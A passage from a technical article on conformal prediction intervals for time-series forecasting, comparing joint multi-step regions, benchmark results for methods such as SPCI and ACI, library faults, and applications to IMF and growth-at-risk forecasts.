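PID control predicted that each error would equal the last known one. This works well 15 minutes ahead, where errors evidently persist. At 60 minutes, the last known error comes from a forecast issued an hour earlier. If it were unrelated to the next error, adding it would double the variance. AcMCP avoids this problem and has the narrowest intervals at 60 minutes, but the penalty for its misses slightly outweighs the benefit of the narrower width, so plain split conformal prediction scores better. One month of prices in one region isn't enough to show which method is better in general.

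*Optimization-based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Forecasting* (2025) reports less favorable results for AcMCP, whose prediction sets were about twice as large as those of PID control on cyclone data and 1.7 times as large on a second data set.

### Regions for the whole path

Instead of correcting 12 separate intervals, a forecaster can give each path a single score and calibrate that. One choice is the largest scaled error,

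max over h of |error at h| / s(h),

where s(h) is the typical size of h-step errors. The region contains every path whose score is at most q, so it is a band extending q × s(h) either side of the forecast. *The Importance of Being a Band* (2021) uses a score of this type for whole curves and shows that the band has joint coverage by construction when the curves are exchangeable.

Each series now supplies one score, so a 95% band needs only 19 calibration series instead of 239. The band also adjusts to dependence between the errors at different steps. For 12 independent normal errors, q is 2.86, almost the same as with Bonferroni. For a random walk, q is about 2.59, which makes the band 10% narrower. The forecaster has to choose the scales without using the scores that determine q. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) therefore splits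 the calibration series in two, using one part to find the scales that give the smallest region and the other to find q.

A second choice is a joint distance, such as the sum of squared scaled errors. For 12 independent normal errors, a 95% region contains all paths whose sum is at most 21.0. One month can be up to 4.6 standard deviations from its forecast if the other 11 are exactly right, but if all 12 miss by the same amount, the limit is 1.3 each. The region has only about a tenth of the volume of the band based on the largest error.

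However, a 12-dimensional ellipsoid can't be plotted on a sales chart. Plotting its outer limits for each month, 4.6 standard deviations either side of the forecast, would give a band 60% wider than the one based on the largest error. Jordà and colleagues consider such limits unreasonably conservative and propose a narrower band that spreads the uncertainty evenly over the dates. For two independent normal errors, the simplest version of their band extends 1.73 standard deviations either way, which is narrower than a separate 95% interval for each date, and it contains both outcomes only 84% of the time. They acknowledge that the band isn't designed to contain every value on the path.

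They use the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between horizons. With 12 horizons, it requires estimating 78 variances and covariances. In their simulations, estimating these from 40 past forecast paths lowered average coverage by up to 12 percentage points, and using 80 paths lowered it by up to 7.

Both scores also work with the block permutations described earlier, which *Conformal Prediction Bands for Two-Dimensional Functional Time Series* (2022) extends to series of surfaces.

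### Regions that follow current conditions

He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, aim for joint coverage that is also approximately right given current conditions, using a single series. Their method, TRACK-J, works as follows:

1. For each past forecast path, divide the squared error at each horizon by the average of recent squared errors at that horizon.
2. Average these ratios over the H dates to get one score.
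3. Find the 90% point of the past scores, giving more weight to dates when the predictors were similar to today's.
4. Include every future path whose score is no larger.

The score scales each horizon but ignores correlations, so it avoids estimating a covariance matrix.

He and Yang assume a stationary series whose dependence fades fast enough and a score distribution that changes smoothly with the predictors. If it changes at a limited rate, joint coverage given today's predictors differs from 90% by at most a constant times

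n^(−1/(d + 2)) + √((M + L + 2H)/n),

where n is the number of past scores, d the number of predictors used to judge similarity, L the number of observations used to fit each forecast, and M the number of errors in each average. With n = 10,000, d = 2 and M + L + 2H = 100, both terms are 0.1. The constant is unknown, so the bound shows how the error shrinks but gives no numerical guarantee. Halving the first term takes 16 times as much data.

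The table compares TRACK-J with Bonferroni bands at a 90% target. The ranges show coverage in three or four groups of predictor values.

| Data | Dates | TRACK-J | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, noise depends on predictors | 3 | 89.7% (89.6–89.8%) | 90.2% (82.4–93.1%) |
| Simulation, noise depends on predictors | 10 | 89.9% (89.7–90.1%) | 90.4% (88.4–91.2%) |
| Simulation, persistent volatility | 3 | 89.2% (84.9–89.7%) | 91.6% (67.6–95.6%) |
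| Hourly wind power | 10 | 90.4% (84.3–91.7%) | 97.8% (96.3–98.2%) |

In the first simulation, the forecaster knows only the first date's predictors, and later predictors are independent of them. Current conditions therefore matter less over ten dates than over three, and the Bonferroni band's coverage is more even over ten. On the wind data, the Bonferroni band covers far more than 90% of paths, and TRACK-J's regions are smaller.

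He and Yang measure size by the H-th root of the region's volume. In a simulation with constant noise and ten dates, TRACK-J's regions were 8% smaller than the Bonferroni bands by this measure. But for independent normal errors, an ideal ellipsoid is 15% smaller than a Bonferroni band, so the 8% reduction isn't evidence that weighting similar dates helps. With persistent volatility and three dates, TRACK-J's regions had a median size of 32 and a mean of 113, while the Bonferroni bands had a median and mean of 39. When few past dates resemble the present, one extreme score can determine the limit and make the region very large.

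## Which methods do best on real series, and at what cost in width?

For series that drift or depend on their own past, most available guarantees are approximate or apply only over the long run, so judging how well the methods work in practice is largely a matter of testing them on real series.

*Report the Floor* (Manokhin, 2026) compared 19 methods with about the simplest conformal interval, the last-value band. This band uses the latest value as its forecast of the next and takes its half-width from the ranked sizes of past one-step changes. The test used 2,217 real series, including electricity demand, road traffic and weather, recorded at intervals from one minute to one day. Each series supplied 800 values for fitting and 300 one-step forecasts with a 95% coverage target.

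| Method | Mean coverage | Series on which it scored better than the last-value band | Band's interval score relative to the method's (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-value band | 91% | – | – |
| SPCI | 89% | 76% | 29% worse |
| Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) | 90% | 67% | 10% worse |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 86% | 56% | 9% worse |
| Conformal seasonal pools | 85% | 29% | 26% better |

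None of the 19 methods averaged more than 91% coverage, against a target of 95%. The missing four points must come from dependence between the changes or from shifts in the series, not from small samples. With 799 past changes, the last-value band uses the 760th smallest, which would guarantee 95% coverage if the changes were exchangeable.

The last-value band was typically 13% to 36% wider than the intervals from the adaptive methods that beat it on interval score. At the 95% level, each miss adds a penalty of 40 times its distance from the interval. SPCI can therefore cover slightly less and still score better if its intervals are narrow in calm periods and widen before large errors.

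The comparison doesn't isolate how each method sets its width. The learned conformal methods forecast with a regression on past values instead of the last value, so some of SPCI's advantage may come from better point forecasts. The ranking also depends on the data. SPCI beat the band on 96% of the 862 series in one traffic collection, which made up 39% of the sample, but on only 29% of 207 traffic series from Los Angeles. Each series needed at least 1,100 values, so a monthly series would have had to span 92 years to qualify.

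### Many steps ahead

Manokhin also tested forecasts for the next 24 hours or 30 days, again with 95% intervals. He used the six datasets on which other researchers had introduced DeepNPTS, a neural network that learns which past values to draw its forecasts from. The ranks in the table are based on the continuous ranked probability score, which evaluates the whole forecast distribution.

| Method | Coverage | Average rank among eight methods |
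|---|---|---|
| Conformal seasonal pools, adaptive version | 89% | 3.5 |
| DeepNPTS | 66% | 4.5 |
| Band that switches between last and seasonal value | 84% | 4.6 |
| Seasonal band | 85% | 4.7 |
| NPTS | 95% | 5.4 |
| Last-value band | 76% | 5.7 |

DeepNPTS's intervals missed a third of outcomes, although Manokhin tested only one configuration and better tuning might help. The simple conformal bands came closer to the target coverage but still missed it by at least 10 percentage points. NPTS draws its forecasts from the series' whole history without training a network. Its intervals covered 95% of outcomes but were so wide that it ranked second to last.

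The last-value band does badly here because it keeps its one-step width at every horizon. In a random walk, 24-step errors are √24 = 4.9 times as large as one-step errors, so a 95% band that kept its one-step width would cover only 31% of outcomes at the last step. On four hourly datasets, the band's coverage fell from 99% one hour ahead to 64% later in the day. The seasonal band repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same hour yesterday, and did better than the last-value band after two or three hours. The switching band uses one or the other at each horizon, based on their past errors, and its coverage stayed between 85% and 99% on the same datasets.

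### Why do the benchmarks disagree?

Sabashvili benchmarked interval methods on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, using ARIMA forecasts up to 12 months ahead. Split conformal prediction, which ranked past errors separately for each horizon, met its 90% target and had the best interval scores. SPCI had the lowest coverage of all the methods. Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, also found coverage below 90% for SPCI in simulations with strongly autocorrelated errors.

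| Test | Target | Simplest conformal interval | ACI | EnbPI | SPCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manokhin, real series, one step | 95% | 91% | 90% | At most 91% | 89% |
| Sabashvili, monthly sales, 12 steps | 90% | Met | Met | Fell short | Fell short |
| Stocker and colleagues, simulated stable series | 90% | About 90% | About 90% | About 90% | – |
| Stocker and colleagues, simulated shift in the mean | 90% | 84% | About 90% | About 90% | – |
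| Manokhin, simulated autocorrelated errors | 90% | – | – | 89% | 85% |

SPCI's coverage is too low in all three tests that include it, so the results differ mainly in its interval scores. SPCI predicts the next error from the latest ones, and it probably did well in one benchmark and badly in the other because past errors were more useful in the first. When forecasting one step ahead, it has a recent error and hundreds of earlier ones to learn from. When forecasting twelve months ahead, the latest known error comes from a forecast issued a year ago, and monthly series are short. ARIMA also models much of the dependence between successive values, which leaves less of a pattern in the errors for SPCI to learn.

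Stocker and colleagues simulated their data, which gave them more control over the conditions. Each series had 300 values each for fitting, calibration and testing, and they repeated each experiment 50 times. On stable series, plain split conformal intervals were about as narrow as those from ACI, while EnbPI's were the widest. When the mean rose at the start of the test period by one standard deviation of the noise, plain split conformal coverage dropped to 84%, and using only the 50 latest calibration errors lowered it to 81%.

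Exponential and linear weights kept coverage near 90% after the same shift. This is hard to explain, because in the set-up that Stocker and colleagues describe, all the weighted errors come from before the shift, so no choice of weights could have reflected the shift.

Some differences between benchmarks may come from software. In the *pyconformal* paper, Manokhin audited 13 other packages and found about 30 faults. The Python library statsforecast bases its conformal intervals on only two past errors by default. Even the larger of the two exceeds just two thirds of new errors, and the library's 90% intervals covered 63% to 65% of outcomes on independent data. Sabashvili found that the library's conformal intervals fell short of their stated coverage with default settings, quite possibly for this reason.

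Two other packages invalidate ACI's long-run guarantee by stopping αₜ from going below zero. In one of them, ACI missed 14%, 20% and 33% of outcomes on three drifting sequences, above the theorem's limit of 10.6%. The R version of AcMCP has the opposite problem, because one of its default settings uses the largest error in the whole history, including errors a forecaster would not yet know. The basic split conformal routines in the main libraries passed every test.

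### How much width does coverage cost?

Manokhin also compared 90% intervals around the same point forecasts for three real series, up to seven days or 24 hours ahead. The first two columns show statsforecast's intervals, and the third shows split conformal intervals based on all the errors known at the time of each forecast. Each cell gives coverage and median width.

| Series | Two past errors | Ten past errors | All known errors |
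|---|---|---|---|
| Daily births in the US | 61%, 518 | 81%, 890 | 91%, 1,234 |
| Daily flow of the Saugeen River | 66%, 10.7 | 79%, 29.0 | 91%, 74.8 |
| Hourly electricity demand in Victoria, Australia | 65%, 1,015 | 82%, 1,839 | 91%, 2,393 |

The extra width needed for the last ten or so points of coverage depends on the tails of the error distribution. If errors were normal, going from ten errors to all known errors would require intervals 25% wider for electricity and 36% wider for the river. The actual increases were 30% and 158%. River flow forecasts probably have occasional very large errors, and a 90% interval has to be wide enough to cover many of them.

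Wider intervals don't always mean better coverage. AcMCP without its error-prediction term covered 89% to 90% of outcomes on these series, about the same as split conformal prediction, but its intervals were 1.6 to 3.1 times as wide.

### Economic forecasts with 11 past errors

Economists rarely have hundreds of past forecast errors. Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, put intervals around the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) forecasts of growth and inflation in seven countries. The IMF issues these forecasts every spring and fall, for the current year and the next. For each country, variable and horizon, the 80% interval is the forecast plus or minus the ninth smallest of the last 11 absolute errors.

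The rank argument implies that this interval would cover 9/12 = 75% of outcomes if the errors were exchangeable. Using the tenth smallest error instead would raise this to 83%. Becker and colleagues also tried an interval from the second smallest to the tenth smallest signed error, which would cover only 8/12 = 67%. The table compares these figures with actual coverage from 2001 to 2012, the period Becker and colleagues used to choose between the two versions.

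| Forecast | Growth, absolute errors | Growth, signed errors | Inflation, absolute errors | Inflation, signed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current year, issued in fall | 76% | 65% | 76% | 64% |
| Current year, issued in spring | 76% | 67% | 75% | 65% |
| Next year, issued in fall | 73% | 70% | 67% | 54% |
| Next year, issued in spring | 64% | 55% | 67% | 54% |
| Rank argument | 75% | 67% | 75% | 67% |

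For the current year, coverage is always within three percentage points of what the rank argument predicts. Becker and colleagues chose absolute errors partly for their better coverage, but ranks alone account for about eight points of that improvement. Most next-year intervals fell further short, so the errors behind them were probably not exchangeable.

From 2013 to 2023, the chosen intervals had close to the stated coverage overall. There are at most 77 outcomes per variable and horizon, and they provide less evidence than the same number of independent outcomes would, because the seven countries went through the same pandemic and rise in inflation.

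#### A direct comparison with model-based intervals

Becker and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian vector autoregression, which forecasts growth and inflation jointly from their past values. They calculated two sets of 80% intervals, one from the model's own forecast distribution and one from its last 11 absolute errors. Across two variables and four horizons, the intervals from past errors had the better interval score in five cases and those from the model's distribution in three. The two scores never differed by more than 13%.

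The source of the point forecast mattered more. For spring forecasts of current-year growth, intervals around the IMF's forecasts scored 3.8, while both versions of the intervals around the autoregression's forecasts scored above 5. In 24 tests against time series models, the IMF-based intervals were significantly better four times and never significantly worse.

The years 2020 to 2023 show a weakness of using only 11 errors. For spring forecasts of next year's inflation, 80% intervals based on the IMF's errors covered just 24% of outcomes. For the autoregression, intervals from past errors covered 52% and those from the model's distribution 80%. One likely reason is that the last 11 errors came mostly from years of stable inflation, while the model's variance estimate used the whole record. For growth at the same horizon, none of the three sets of intervals covered more than 44%. These percentages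 rest on 25 outcomes from four years, and Becker and colleagues warn against judging methods by a period known for its extremes.

### Growth-at-risk

Growth-at-risk is a low quantile of future GDP growth, such as the rate that growth should fall below only 5% of the time. Central banks use it to assess recession risk. *Calibrated Quantile Prediction for Growth-at-Risk* (Bogani, Fontana and colleagues, 2024) estimated it from US quarterly data for 1973 to 2016, using past growth and an index of financial conditions, and corrected each model's estimates with a one-sided version of conformalized quantile regression.

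The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated share of outcomes below each quantile estimate and the actual share, before and after the conformal correction. The comparison covers 20 quantile levels from 1% to 95%.

| Model | One quarter ahead | One year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression, financial index | 12.5 → 7.5 | 17.7 → 11.5 |
| Quantile regression, components of the index | 7.5 → 2.8 | 7.9 → 2.3 |
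| Quantile forest, financial index | 10.4 → 1.7 | 19.2 → 9.1 |
| Quantile forest, components of the index | 6.4 → 5.1 | 9.4 → 8.6 |

The correction reduced the gap in all eight cases, but Bogani and colleagues found no evidence that the formal guarantee held. The guarantee limits how often growth falls below the estimated quantile, and the actual rate was often above that limit. The sample is also too short for the most extreme quantile. It contains at most 176 quarters, so an even split leaves at most 88 for calibration, but a finite 1% lower limit requires at least 99.

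In simulations with 98 observations and many predictors, the correction reduced the average gap for quantile regression from 8.0 points to 1.2. With two predictors and a correct model, the gap was only 1.1 points before the correction, which raised it to 1.5 because it left fewer observations for fitting. The study measures calibration but not width, so it doesn't show whether the corrected estimates became less informative.

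### Intervals for averaged models

Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, applied full conformal prediction to averages of several models, re-estimating the models and their weights for each proposed outcome. Unlike Bayesian model averaging, the method doesn't need a model close to the truth. For exchangeable data, the usual coverage guarantee holds even if every model is wrong. For time series, the guarantee is asymptotic and requires a stationary series and, in most cases, weights that converge as data accumulate.

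The first simulation had 150 exchangeable observations and averaged 16 models, all of them wrong. Coverage was close to the stated level. Splitting the sample left 75 observations for fitting but made the intervals only slightly wider on average. Intervals that adapted to changing variance were wider because they used a conservative variance estimate. In a second simulation, which imitated forecasts of stock returns in excess of the risk-free rate, coverage was close to the stated level with 100 observations and closer with 200.

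Qu and colleagues also applied the method to two real datasets, and coverage was adequate in both. Estimated weights gave more accurate forecasts than equal weights when combining 63 models of 414 Taipei house prices, but equal weights were more accurate when combining 20 single-predictor models of excess stock returns. The conformal step works with either choice, but better weights reduce forecast errors and so allow narrower intervals.

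### Are valid intervals too wide to use?

Critics can object that a guarantee is worth little if the interval is too wide to guide a decision. In the simple case where errors are independent and normal with mean zero, we can calculate how much of the width comes from the conformal method itself by comparing conformal intervals with exact normal intervals that use Student's t distribution.

| Target | Past errors | Extra average width of the conformal interval |
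|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 90% | 18 | 24% |
| 90% | 19 | 2% |
| 95% | 19 | 4% |
| 99% | 19 | Infinite |
| 99% | 99 | 5% |

Ranking the errors costs little when their number suits the target, as 9 and 19 do for a 90% interval but 18 does not.

A correct parametric model has a clear advantage when there are too few past errors for the target coverage, as in the fifth row. It can also use every observation both to fit the forecast and to estimate its uncertainty. If it describes how volatility changes, its intervals can be narrower in calm periods than conformal intervals of fixed width.

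Sabashvili compared conformal intervals with ARIMA's own normal intervals, which also met the 90% target on the monthly sales data. At first, split conformal prediction, ARIMA's normal intervals and ACI did not differ significantly in interval score. On a larger set of series, they ranked in that order, but the benchmark reports ranks, which don't show how large the differences were. Sabashvili also used different software for the split conformal and ARIMA intervals, so their point forecasts may have differed.

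Comparable evidence for exponential smoothing is scarcer. Manokhin used an automatic exponential smoothing model to forecast the Saugeen River, and split conformal intervals around its forecasts covered 90.0% of outcomes. Neither of Manokhin's studies tested the intervals that exponential smoothing or ARIMA calculates from its own formula.

A user who finds a valid 90% interval too wide can choose a lower coverage target. In the earlier example with 19 sales errors, the 80% interval is 22% narrower than the 90% one. The manufacturer can use it if the plan allows for sales to fall outside the interval in one quarter out of five.
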